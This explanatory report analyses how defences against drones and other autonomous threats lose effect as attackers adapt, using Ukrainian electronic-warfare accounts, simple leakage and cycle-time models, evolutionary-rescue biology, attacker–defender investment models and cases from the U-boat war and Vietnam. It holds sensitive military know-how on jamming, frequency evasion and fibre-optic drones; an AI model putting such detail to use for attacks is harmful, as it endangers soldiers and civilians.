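# Autonomous weapons and agents that adapt to counter-measures: why partial success does not last, and how militaries can plan for it

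## What adapts, and how a threat can answer a counter-measure

Armies defend against drones and other self-steering weapons by jamming their radio links, shooting them down, deceiving their sensors or putting obstacles in their way. These defences rarely stop everything. The people who build and fly the weapons look at what failed, change it and try again, so a defence that works well one month may do little a few months later. Planners face a related problem with computer programs that carry out tasks on their own, which defenders counter by blocking their access to other machines or shutting them off.

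Ihor Shutyi, who commands the electronic warfare company of Ukraine's 56th Separate Motorized Infantry Brigade, saw one such defence become less effective during 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* retells his account. Early that year, the brigade's vehicles carried jammers, transmitters that drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Drivers saw first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones steered through a video feed, drop to the ground in front of their pickups. By spring, the standard jamming module, built for frequencies around 900 MHz, was no longer enough because Russian drones were using frequencies between 750 and 1050 MHz. A vehicle needed four or five modules by summer and seven by autumn, which was more than a pickup's generator could power. At the end of the year, drones appeared that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot and have no radio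 link to jam. This is one officer's recollection, and he gives no count of drones stopped, but the order of events is clear enough.

### The basic terms

A counter-measure is anything a defender does to make a threat fail. Shutyi's jammers were one example, and guns, decoys, physical barriers and blocked computer accounts are others. Jamming is a branch of electronic warfare, which means using radio energy to detect, jam or deceive an opponent's links, navigation and sensors, and protecting one's own.

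Adaptation is a change in equipment, software or tactics that restores some of the effect a counter-measure took away. *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts* (Jackson, 2007) describes the same behaviour in terrorist groups, which respond to defences that limit or threaten them by changing what they do to rebuild their capabilities and security. The recovery is often incomplete. The fibre-optic drones Russia used to escape jamming are slower and less manoeuvrable, according to Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*.

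A counter-measure achieves a partial reduction when it stops a large share of the threat but leaves survivors, producers or designers able to continue, as it did for Shutyi's brigade in early 2024. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Mint that electronic warfare suppresses 70 to 95 per cent of the radio-controlled drones that his side detects in his sector. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims that its systems detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and neutralised around 7,500, or roughly 65 per cent. The remainder is leakage, the number or share of attacking systems that get past the defence. Both figures count only drones that the defender detected, and the officer's covers only radio-controlled ones. If the opponent switches to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, the officer's percentage can stay the same while the troops under the jammer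 become less safe.

The adaptation cycle is the time from the first use of a counter-measure to the fielding of a working answer to it. *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (Blais, October 2026) puts the average time for developing a counter-measure to new technology in Ukraine at six weeks. The full cycle should be longer, because it also includes production and delivery. The average also covers very different cases. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret told The Kyiv Independent, for *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that his unit can lose the ability to bring down a particular drone overnight, when Russian engineers change its programming or hardware.

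Attackers and defenders each adapt to the other. When an attacker changes frequency, the defender responds with a new jammer, which the attacker's engineers then have to overcome.

### Where adaptation happens

Some responses happen during the mission, when onboard software reacts in fractions of a second to what the antennas and camera pick up. By the end of 2024, Russian drones and missiles carried Chinese-made antennas that can sense where a jamming signal comes from and, as Mint describes, use algorithms to dodge it. Some radio-controlled drones change frequency in flight, and others navigate on their own through interference, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025).

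It is debatable whether this counts as adaptation. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues for the Australian Army's research centre, separates flexibility (choosing from a fixed set of options) from adaptability (creating or modifying an approach). A radio that hops between frequencies is flexible in this sense, because engineers set its options before take-off. West, Keene and colleagues call change during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". One-way attack drones are further limited because they destroy themselves, and whatever their sensors recorded is lost unless they sent the data home first. Some experimental systems, however, do learn from a defence.

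Much more adaptation happens between missions, across a whole fleet. Engineers collect recordings from earlier flights, retrain a recognition model or rewrite control software, and send the new version to every drone of the type. West and colleagues describe a case from mid-2022, when Russian troops began to use camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Soldiers sent new images of the camouflage to volunteer technicians, who retrained the model, and within days a software patch let the drones find Russian positions again. The account gives no detection rates from before or after the patch, so it is better evidence of how quickly the repair was made than of how well it worked. The article sets a goal of 24 to 48 hours from observation to update for an army that wants to do this routinely.

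Radio software can change in the same way. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both used DJI Mavics, which are Chinese-made commercial quadcopters. Within months of the first jamming of Mavics, operators received new firmware (the software stored in a device's own chips) that let their existing drones switch frequencies, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*.

Retraining depends on somebody noticing the failure. In a training exercise that West and colleagues retell, US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file, movements that its training data did not contain. To fix this, technicians would have had to record the missed detections and retrain the model on them. After an exercise, the Marines can explain what they did, but a wartime opponent will not, and the system's log has no entry for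 a detection it missed.

The broadest adaptation happens among the engineers, operators and suppliers behind the weapon or the defence. They learn from wreckage, intercepted video, radio surveillance and crew reports. Istek, who leads electronic warfare in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda about a drone his unit could not jam. Its chip supported frequencies from 300 to 1100 MHz. Russian pilots might be flying at 700 or 900 MHz that week, but a firmware update could move them anywhere in that range, so his unit orders jammers for the unused frequencies in advance.

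Most of the delay also arises in the organisation. Night Watch, a Ukrainian jamming unit, and its supplier worked around the clock for three months to overcome the Chinese-made antennas, and Mint reports that the Russians then fitted more antennas. Even when a unit knows which counter-measure it needs, it may lack the parts. Secret told The Kyiv Independent that he needed around 150 units of a device that depended on American chips, and waited ten or eleven months for twelve. What one brigade learns may also not reach the next, because, according to Istek, few units keep detailed records of their electronic warfare equipment and command gives no clear guidance on how to collect and report the information.

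### How autonomous fielded drones are in late 2026

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out some or all of a task, such as steering to a target, without a person directing each step. Many drones in Ukraine are autonomous in this sense for the last part of their flight. They use machine-vision guidance, software that follows a target in the camera picture, so they can finish an attack after losing the radio link.

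*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) describes a test that its reporters watched in October 2026. A pilot flew an FPV drone by hand and selected a car moving along a dirt road. When a red flash on his monitor showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, using a neural network that its makers trained on hours of combat footage. Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model.

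In most reporting from the second half of 2026, a person picks the target and software completes the approach. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* cites an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment who says that all systems now in the field keep significant human involvement, above all in the choice of target. Meduza adds that every drone still needs at least one operator. The experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* do not expect the operator to disappear soon. One of them says the onboard software compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces accordingly. Some Russian Geran attack drones, derived from the Iranian Shahed, steer by camera to a target that a pilot has selected.

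There are exceptions. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, goes through them in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026):

- Russia reportedly fielded the V2U in early 2025, a drone configured to select and attack targets without an operator after launch. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, and variants from late 2025 had no external communications equipment that would suggest a pilot.
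- In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians.
- Ukraine's then defence minister said the same month that his forces had struck in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine has not mass-produced it.

Accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike differ on how much the drone decided for itself. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) states that analysis of the debris showed the drone chose its target by itself. In McAuliffe's account, operators selected the petrol station as the target area, and the software picked only the final aim point. The Ukrainian article also mentions the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can work with or without a pilot, so the degree of human control is already adjustable on some drones.

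McAuliffe finds no reliable estimate of how common such drones are, but infers from reports of their use that drones with any autonomous functions are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed. Many of the statements about human control come from Ukrainian manufacturers and officers, who have an interest in giving that assurance, and outsiders know less about Russian practice. Even so, people seem to do most of the adapting in late 2026. For example, engineers developed machine-vision guidance as an answer to jamming, and the drone only executes it. Once a drone has locked on by itself, Russia's Volna Kupol Garant, a $1.5 million complex for jamming Starlink satellite links, has no link to break (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

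### Ways to answer a defence

People do most of the adapting, so research on how they respond to defences is a good guide to what they may try. According to *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018), an attacker who meets a new defence can substitute another tactic or target, hide from the defence, avoid it without changing the target, attack it, or absorb its effects and carry on. The paper also includes other organisational changes that compensate for the defence. An earlier list from RAND, the American research institute, included substituting technologies, avoiding the defence and destroying it.

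The drone war has examples of each option. The fibre-optic drone is a substitution, since it replaces the radio link with a cable. Drones can hide by flying low. According to Meduza, crews plot the routes of long-range drones close to the ground, where even a radar on a mast detects them only a few kilometres out. Drones also avoid defences. Secret showed The Kyiv Independent a map of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its jammer, and the later paths bend around the position. Such detours reduce the attacker's range, so the jammer affects even drones that it never jams.

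A threat can attack the defence itself. Jammers are easy to find and destroy because transmitting gives away their position, and Russia's large jamming systems are expensive targets for the drones they are supposed to stop. Euromaidan Press reports in *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* that Russia has also mounted jammers on the rear of some Shahed-type drones to disrupt the interceptor drones that chase them, though the Ukrainian deputy defence minister who described them declined to call this a "super innovation". A threat can also absorb its losses. On an ordinary night, Russia launches 100 to 200 long-range drones, knowing that Ukraine will stop many of them.

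Organisational change is harder to observe from outside. A probable example is the manufacturer of Kometa, the module that protects Russian drones against interference with satellite navigation. Ukraine's military intelligence agency told The Kyiv Independent that sanctions and export controls have forced the manufacturer to look for alternative suppliers and replacement components.

Jackson and colleagues built their scheme for terrorist groups. They tested it on past responses by al-Qa'ida and its associates, and on a convenience sample of jihadist message boards and seized documents. The list of options seems to apply to armies with little change. Armies probably differ in which options they prefer, because a state with factories can absorb losses for longer than a small group can, and it has laboratories to produce substitutes.

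### Recovery by replacement and recovery by change

An attacker recovers by replacement when it makes up its losses with more of the same weapon, flown in the same way. It recovers by change when it changes the weapon or how it is flown. West and colleagues similarly distinguish resilience from adaptability. A resilient unit regroups and returns to the fight, but if it only restores what it had before, it risks failing again for the same reason.

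More of the existing defence is enough against replacement, provided the defender can afford it. Whether it is enough against change depends on how deep the change goes. Russia has been fitting Shaheds with larger jam-resistant antennas, and *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) reports an estimate by intelligence officials and experts that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone. Jamming still works against these drones, but no number of jammers will stop a fibre-optic drone.

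Russia's jet-powered attack drones lie somewhere between these cases. Nearly half of them escaped interception at the beginning of summer 2026, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). In early October they were still getting past nearly half of the air defences, according to *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026). By December the Ukrainian General Staff was claiming an interception rate of 77.4 per cent. If that figure is right, the defender took about half a year to recover most of the drop in interceptions caused by the new engine, and more than a fifth of the drones still got through.

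Replacement and change can look alike to a defender who counts only hits. The number of drones that get through may double because Russia launches twice as many of the old type, or because it launches the same number of a better type. The interception rate falls only in the second case. To tell the two apart, the defender has to record launches as well as hits for each type of drone.

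## The arithmetic of partial reduction and recovery

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 drones against a defender whose jammer stops 90 per cent of the drones it can affect. Ten of the drones are immune, perhaps because they carry an unusual radio. After each attack, the attacker rebuilds the force to 1,000 with the same mix of drones as those that got through. In this hypothetical case, the defence can lose nearly all its effect even though the jammer still stops 90 per cent of the drones it can affect.

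In the first wave, all 10 immune drones and 99 of the other 990 get through, for a leakage of 109. The immune share rises from 1 per cent of the drones launched to 9 per cent of the survivors, so the next wave contains about 92 immune drones.

| Wave | Immune drones at launch | Drones that get through | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 109 | 89% |
| 2 | 92 | 183 | 82% |
| 3 | 503 | 552 | 45% |
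| 4 | 910 | 919 | 8% |

If b is the immune share at launch and e is the jammer's effectiveness against the rest, the immune share of the next wave is

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − e)).

The denominator is the share of the whole force that gets through. The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of immune drones for each vulnerable one. The jammer lets through every immune drone and one in ten of the others, so the odds rise tenfold with each wave. They start at 10:990 and reach 100:990, 1,000:990 and 10,000:990 after the first, second and third waves. With effectiveness e, the odds grow by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per wave.

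A better jammer speeds this up. At 99 per cent effectiveness, only 20 drones get through in the first wave, but the odds then rise a hundredfold, and 507 and 990 get through in the next two. Over four waves, the 99 per cent jammer lets through about 2,500 drones and the 90 per cent jammer about 1,760. In this example, the 99 per cent jammer is the better choice only if the attacker attacks once or the defender replaces the jammer before the second wave.

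Counting hits also gives the defender little warning. In the second wave the jammer still stops 82 per cent of the drones, but half of those that get through are immune. *A holistic approach in herbicide resistance research and management* describes a similar lag in a simulation where farmers control weeds only with the herbicide glyphosate. Resistance from a genetic mutation passes 20 per cent after 7.4 years on average, but the weeds exceed the acceptable density of one plant per square metre only after 9.7 years. A defender who examined the drones that got through could see the change before it showed in the hit count.

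The example's assumption that 1 per cent of the force starts out immune favours the attacker. *Contrasting plant ecological benefits endowed by naturally occurring EPSPS resistance mutations* starts its model of a glyphosate-sprayed weed with one resistant gene copy in a million, and one in a million million for a rarer double mutation. If one drone in a million starts out immune and the odds of immunity grow tenfold with each wave, it takes six waves to make half the force immune, compared with two in the example. But in a force of 1,000, a starting share that small usually means that no drone is immune, so the attacker has nothing to copy.

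### When a counter-measure can eliminate a threat

If each of N units has an independent chance b of being immune, the chance that none is immune is (1 − b)^N. If b is 1 per cent, that chance is about 82 per cent for 20 units and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. A counter-measure that stops every vulnerable unit will therefore probably eliminate a group of 20 drones, but almost certainly not an army of 1,000. The jammer in the example misses a tenth of the vulnerable drones, so it could not eliminate either force in one wave.

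This calculation assumes that each drone's chance of being immune is independent of the others'. Drones from one production line carry the same radio, so either all of them are immune or none is. If 1,000 drones share a single design, and that design has a 1 per cent chance of being immune, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them is immune. N is therefore better understood as the number of different designs, and a standardised force is easier to wipe out than a varied one of the same size. *Facilitated Adaptation as A Conservation Tool in the Present Climate Change Context* describes a similar effect in threatened species. Small populations tend to have less genetic variety, so they are less likely to contain a useful variant, and they are also more likely to lose it by chance.

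### Evolutionary rescue

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population heading for extinction after an environmental change adapts fast enough to survive. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) models a sudden change after which ordinary individuals no longer replace themselves. Their numbers shrink while those of a rare, better adapted type grow, so the total follows a U-shaped curve. The drone example produces the same curve if the attacker can build only two drones for each one that got through. The force falls from 1,000 to 218 and then to 80, before recovering to 88, 162 and 320. At its low point, the force is 92 per cent smaller than it was originally, but half of the remaining drones are immune.

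One immune individual does not guarantee that a declining population will recover. In Orr and Unckless's model, a single copy of a useful mutation usually disappears by chance before it can spread. Its chance of lasting is about 2(s − r), where r is the rate at which the ordinary type declines per generation and s is the mutant's advantage over it. If s is 2 per cent and r is 1 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. Drones with a useful peculiarity can be lost in the same way, because a gunner shoots them down or nobody notices why they got through. The elimination formula therefore somewhat understates the defender's chances, at least where the attacker copies by accident.

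New ways around a counter-measure can also arise after it appears. Orr and Unckless find that the expected number of new mutants before extinction is N × u/r, where N is the starting population, u is the mutation rate and r is the rate of decline, so a slower decline leaves more chances for a new mutant. Similarly, an attacker can try something different on each sortie. With 1,000 reusable drones and no replacements, it can fly about 1,100 sorties if it loses 90 per cent of the force in each wave, and 10,000 if it loses 10 per cent.

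*Adapt or perish* (Marrec and Bitbol, 2020) uses calculations and simulations to study a microbial population in gradually worsening conditions. If M is the number of mutants expected to appear and take over while the environment deteriorates, the chance of rescue is 1 − e^(−M), where e is about 2.718. The elimination formula has nearly the same form, since (1 − b)^N is close to e^(−bN) when b is small. Rescue is more likely with a larger population, a higher mutation probability or a slower deterioration. Mutants that appear late have a better chance of taking over, because their advantage is larger by then and they have fewer competitors.

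For a defender, this is an argument against introducing a counter-measure gradually. Switching it on and off may have a similar drawback. In the model of *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment*, new mutations help to save a population only if each harsh spell ends before the population would die out, but mutants that already existed can save it however long the spells last.

The comparison with biology holds only in part, because engineers can change a design deliberately, while mutations are random. The attacker in the wave example doesn't use this advantage and copies the 99 drones that survived by luck along with the 10 immune ones. An engineer who could tell them apart would build 1,000 immune drones for the next wave, and leakage would jump from 109 to 1,000. Engineers can also learn from drones that failed, whereas a dead microbe leaves no descendants. Real recovery can therefore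 be much faster than the example suggests.

### What slows or limits recovery

An immune drone usually costs more than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the attacker could instead send k ordinary drones, of which k(1 − e) would get through a jammer that stops a fraction e of them. Against a jammer that stops 90 per cent, the immune drone is worth buying only if k is below 10. Against one that stops 99 per cent, it is worth buying if k is below 100, so a better defence makes more expensive workarounds worthwhile.

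Suppose the immune drone costs twice as much. The attacker's budget then buys 500 of them, and all get through. The jammer no longer stops any drones, but it has halved the size of the attack. The defender has to keep it running, because otherwise the attacker could return to the cheaper drone. Resistance can similarly put weeds at a disadvantage, and *Non-Target-Site Resistance to Herbicides* lists the fitness cost of resistance genes among the factors that affect how resistance spreads.

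Survivors may also have little resistance to pass on. *Interpopulation variability and adaptive potential for reduced glyphosate sensitivity in Alopecurus myosuroides* reports an experiment in which researchers selected six populations of black-grass, a weed, with glyphosate over two generations. Between 21 and 46 per cent of the plants survived in the first generation and between 13 and 33 per cent in the second. Survival fell in four populations, stayed level in one and rose in one. If the first survivors had been immune and had passed on their immunity, nearly all of the second generation should have lived. The experiment did find some inheritance, since a higher dose killed every plant in five of the six unselected lines, while up to 16 per cent of the twice-selected plants survived it.

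Unreliable copying changes the drone example considerably. If the attacker reproduces the immunity of only half the immune drones that got through, leakage rises from 109 to 141, 246 and 397, then levels off at 500. If it reproduces the immunity of one in ten or fewer, immunity dies out and leakage drifts back towards 100. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* models a similar case, a gene whose carriers can switch between a well-adapted and a poorly adapted form. In that model, the number of carriers in the well-adapted form when conditions change is the main influence on what follows.

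The example also assumes that the attacker can keep rebuilding indefinitely. If its factories stop after the second wave, 292 of 2,000 drones have got through and the defence has stopped 85 per cent, although it was about to fail. A war can also end before the defence fails. *What it Takes to Win Brief*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American defence think-tank, notes that one side is sometimes "saved by the bell" when a conflict ends just before the competition moves into a new mode.

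### Adding time

The defender can change the counter-measure before immunity becomes widespread. If it fields a new jammer after every second wave, and 1 per cent of the drones are immune to each new model, the number of drones that get through alternates between 109 and 183, and the defence stops 85 per cent on average. If it changes jammers only after every fourth wave, the average drops to 56 per cent.

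A simpler calculation leaves out the gradual decline. Say that a counter-measure works with effectiveness e for A weeks, until the opponent fields an answer, and then does nothing for D weeks, until the defender fields a reply. Average effectiveness over the whole cycle is

e × A / (A + D).

Engineers work out the availability of a machine in the same way, dividing the time it runs by the total time.

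| Effectiveness when it works | Weeks the opponent needs (A) | Weeks the defender needs (D) | Average effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 12 | 30% |
| 99% | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| 90% | 6 | 1 | 77% |
| 90% | 1 | 12 | 7% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 45% |

When the defender needs 12 weeks to reply, improving the jammer from 90 to 99 per cent effectiveness raises the average over time by three percentage points. A perfect jammer would add hardly more, because the defender has a working jammer only a third of the time. Cutting the reply from 12 weeks to 3 doubles the average. Six weeks is close to Blais's average for Ukraine, and 12 weeks is close to the time Night Watch needed, but observed cycle times vary widely.

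The bottom three rows of the table show the effect of early preparation. A defender with a counter-measure in reserve might need one week to field it, which brings the average to 77 per cent. An opponent who has prepared an answer can reduce the average to 7 per cent. If both have prepared, the defence works every other week and averages 45 per cent.

The formula probably understates the value of a counter-measure, because it assumes that the counter-measure has no effect once the opponent adapts. If the jammer keeps half its effect after that point, the average with A at 6 and D at 12 is 60 per cent, the same as the defender would get by replying in three weeks. The formula also describes a long contest, whereas in an operation that lasts six weeks the defender has the full 90 per cent throughout.

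Computer security has a similar model in FlipIt, a game in which an attacker and a defender seize a resource from each other and try to hold it for as long as possible. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a version in which each side moves at fixed intervals from a random starting time. Each move lowers that side's payoff, which limits how often it is worth moving. Here too, one side holds the whole resource at any moment. If the defender moves every 6 weeks and the attacker every 12, the attacker keeps the resource for 3 weeks on average before losing it again, so the defender holds it for three quarters of the time. Neither side waits to see the other's move, so the model describes routine password changes fairly well but is a poor fit for engineers who start work only after a failure.

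### Whether the race settles down

Both sides can change how much they spend as the contest goes on. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this for a cyber attacker and a defender who invest in AI. The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)).

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and h is how much AI strengthens the attack. The defender's investment is d, the quality of the signals it works with is s, and the effectiveness of each unit of defence is δ. The attacker's investment raises h and lowers δ. With invented values of 50 per cent for q₀, 1 for h and 9 for the product δds, the chance of a breach is 9 per cent. If the attacker then doubles h and halves δ, the chance rises to 27 per cent.

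An attacker gains nothing from lowering δ if the defender has invested nothing. The attacker gains more from finding ways around the defence as the defender invests more, and Bono concludes that this investment can shrink a defender's initial advantage. The price calculation for immune drones supported a similar conclusion.

Bono proves that the race settles at the same point wherever it starts, provided that each side's best level of investment has a limit and there is only one equilibrium (a pair of investments that neither side would want to change). A further result shows that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, if extra attacker investment brings diminishing returns and does not erode the defence too steeply. Exponential erosion, for example, is too steep and can produce several equilibria. The result does not rule out equilibria in which one side invests nothing,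 so the proof of convergence still depends partly on assuming that there is only one equilibrium.

Where the race settles depends on how fast attacker investment erodes the defence:

- If erosion is shallow, AI attacks stop being profitable against a moderately strong defence, and the race quickly reaches an outcome that favours the defender.
- In the middle range both sides invest, and they may overshoot before they settle.
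- If erosion is steep, both sides invest heavily and stay there, in what Bono calls a "costly steady state". An extra unit of attack then tends to achieve more than an extra unit of defence.

A defender that invests late ends up at the same point as one that invests early, but suffers more breaches on the way. The number of systems to defend also matters, unless every warning on one system helps protect all the others. If nothing learned on one system helps on the others, and a fixed capacity for analysing warnings has to cover ten systems, the attacker's initial advantage per unit of investment is ten times as large as with one.

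This result is theoretical, and Bono does not fit it to data on real attacks. In its main version both sides adjust continuously and without delay, whereas the cycle-time formula depends on delay. Bono extends the result to adjustment in separate steps, but only if the steps are small enough to prevent overshooting. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a classic model of arms races, and one possible outcome is a permanent cycle of build-up, exhaustion, détente and renewed fear. Even if spending holds steady, individual counter-measures could be constantly failing and being replaced.

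Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a less reassuring result. The two are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, and they call the paper preliminary. They distinguish detection from removing whatever an attacker could exploit. Detection has to keep up with the attacker, so its long-run cost is proportional to 1/(r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the attacker's capability. With r at 10 per cent, that cost is five times as high at 9 per cent growth as at 5 per cent. Deleting a destructive software tool or withdrawing a credential is a one-time cost, because later attackers cannot use what has been removed.

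Most weaknesses cannot be removed so cleanly. For these, Nagaraj and Lee model a defender who builds up protection at a constant rate while the attacker's growing capability opens new weaknesses. Either protection builds up faster than the attacker can open new weaknesses and the attacker's capability declines, or protection runs out and the danger grows without limit. The outcome depends on where the two sides start, so a defender who starts late can lose the whole contest, whereas in Bono's model a late start leads only to extra breaches along the way. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters throughout, and they say the growth rate of attacker capability, on which much of this depends, has yet to be estimated.

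## Earlier contests: submarines, guided missiles and roadside bombs

The models show how a defence can become less effective, but not how often a defender wins anyway. Three finished contests give some evidence of this. The Allies beat Germany's submarines in the Atlantic in 1943. American aircrews over North Vietnam made it much harder for missiles to hit them, but never eliminated the danger. In Iraq, roadside bombs had almost stopped killing American soldiers by 2010. In Afghanistan they remained just as dangerous, although the same army used much of the same equipment there.

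### Submarines in the Bay of Biscay

German submarines, or U-boats, crossed the Bay of Biscay from bases in western France to the Atlantic. They had to surface regularly to recharge their batteries, and did so at night, when aircrews could hardly see them. *The Radar Battle of the Bay of Biscay* (Lovell, 1945) describes the contest as seen from the British laboratory that developed the aircraft radar.

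British patrol aircraft already carried a radar with a wavelength of 1.5 metres, which could lead them towards a U-boat in the dark, but the crew could not see the boat well enough to attack. In June 1942 some aircraft began to carry the Leigh Light, a searchlight that the crew switched on about a mile from the target. These aircraft made only about 20 night sightings in June and July, but the sightings alarmed the U-boat crews so much that by August they were surfacing in daylight instead. Daytime patrols made nearly 40 sightings in September.

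The Germans answered with a receiver that picked up the radar's transmissions, so that a U-boat could dive before the aircraft arrived. The history website Ghost Bombers describes an early voyage by U-128, which carried five technicians and ended on 10 September 1942. The boat detected several aircraft and dived each time. The adaptation cycle had taken about three months. Sightings were rare that winter, and shipping losses rose sharply in January and February 1943. Diving at every warning meant that a U-boat spent more time under water, but Lovell notes that the British flew too few patrols to make this a nuisance.

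The receiver also seems to have protected U-boats that attacked convoys. According to the naval historian Fisher, Canadian escort ships sank five U-boats in two months in the summer of 1942 and then none for almost four months. Valour Canada's *Battle of the Atlantic* retells his explanation that the receiver covered the wavelengths of the older Canadian radars but not the much shorter wavelength of the new Type 271 radar. Ships that carried the new set began to sink U-boats again.

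The British made the same change in the air. Their new patrol radar, with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, was still many months from production, so in the autumn of 1942 they diverted similar sets from the bomber force. The first two aircraft went on patrol on 1 March 1943. U-boat crews again came under attack at night without warning, and again began to surface by day.

| | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
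| New measure at night | Leigh Light with 1.5 m radar, from June | Leigh Light with 10 cm radar, from March |
| Night sightings in the first two months | About 20 | 37 |
| Daytime sightings in the peak month | Nearly 40 (September) | Nearly 100 (May) |
| Time until a German receiver was in use | About 3 months | About 6 months |

The Allies had run almost the same operation twice, with very different results. Lovell quotes Hitler blaming the setback on "one single technical invention", and Lovell, whose laboratory had built the radar, largely agrees. But from his figures, the daytime patrols seem to have mattered as much. A small number of night aircraft drove the U-boats into daylight, where the patrols of 1943 were much stronger than those of 1942 and had deadlier weapons. At about the same time, the Allies were introducing other measures on the convoy routes, most of which a receiver for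 one radar could not counter. The Naval Submarine League lists escort carriers, long-range Liberator bombers that covered the gap in mid-ocean, better depth charges and direction finders for the U-boats' radio messages.

Germany lost about 40 U-boats in May 1943, more than it could replace with new boats and trained crews, and withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic convoy routes. Merchant shipping losses fell to a very low level by June and stayed there.

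The Germans still responded to the new radar. In September and October 1943, British crews noticed that more of their radar contacts were disappearing as the aircraft approached, and evidence grew that U-boats had a new receiver, called Naxos. Lovell's laboratory had expected this and had been working on a replacement radar since the spring. The new set had four times the power, and its extra range would give U-boats so many warnings that diving at each one would no longer be worthwhile. The operator could also reduce the power as the aircraft approached, which kept the signal at the U-boat constant so that its crew could not tell the aircraft was getting closer.

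The first aircraft with the replacement arrived only at the end of January 1944. For about four months the Germans had a working receiver and the British had no counter to it, much as in the winter of 1942–43. This time the U-boats made no major comeback, which Lovell attributes to their crews' poor morale after the summer.

### Missiles over North Vietnam

On 24 July 1965, a Soviet-designed SA-2 missile destroyed an American F-4C fighter-bomber west of Hanoi. It was the weapon's first success of the Vietnam War. A radar on the ground tracked both the aircraft and the missile, and a transmitter sent the missile steering commands. The Americans could try to detect or jam each of these signals.

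*"Dance with death" in Vietnam War* (2012), an online history, gives the number of missiles fired for each aircraft lost. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *A few words on the NVN SA-2 defenses* gives the losses.

| Year | Missiles fired per aircraft lost | Aircraft lost to missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 18 | 13 |
| 1966 | 35 | 35 |
| 1967 | 57 | 62 |
| 1968 | 107 | 12 |

Neither source is official, and yearly counts disagree. Some show the missile crews doing better in 1967 than in 1966. On these figures, though, a missile was only a third as likely to bring down an aircraft in 1967 as in 1965, yet the Americans lost nearly five times as many aircraft to missiles because North Vietnam fired far more of them. It fired about 30 missiles a month in the first 11 months and about 270 a month between July 1966 and October 1967. Losses dropped in 1968 partly because President Johnson restricted the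 bombing from 1 April.

According to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history, American pilots first relied on warning and manoeuvre. The radar doubled its pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before a launch. A receiver in the cockpit detected the change, and the pilot could then make a diving or climbing turn that the missile could not follow. Pilots could also fly below 3,000 feet, where the missile was ineffective, but this brought them within range of the guns. Machine guns and light anti-aircraft guns caused 90 per cent of American losses between March and December 1965, some of them because pilots were flying low to avoid the missile.

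The Air Force then hung jamming pods under its fighter-bombers and sent out specially equipped aircraft, known as Wild Weasels, to attack the radars. The pods let pilots return to heights the light guns could not reach. In the same region, the loss rate without pods had been four times the rate with them, though Nalty warns that the targets, the weather and the experience of both sides had changed as well. In December 1967 the pods began to jam the signal that told the ground station where its missile was. Over the next four months, North Vietnamese crews fired about 495 missiles at the F-105s hunting their sites. They brought down three, or one for every 165 missiles, and two of those three had been jamming the wrong signal.

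The missile crews changed their methods too. They tracked approaching aircraft with other radars and switched on the guidance radar only when the target was in range, already at the faster pulse rate, so the Americans lost their warning. From 1968 the crews had optical sights, which were immune to jamming but needed clear weather. The sights also made ambushes possible, in which one site's radar drew the pilots' attention while another site aimed by eye and fired from a different direction. By December 1972 the crews were installing radars that used a less heavily jammed frequency band.

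According to *Rolling Thunder Remembered*, the United States lost 72 aircraft to missiles when it resumed full-scale bombing in 1972, more than in 1967. In the B-52 raids of that December, losses depended partly on how predictable the bombers were. *Patterns and Predictability* records no B-52 losses on the night of 23 December, when planners chose a weakly defended target and let pilots vary their altitude. The North Vietnamese then used a Christmas pause in the raids to improve their defences.

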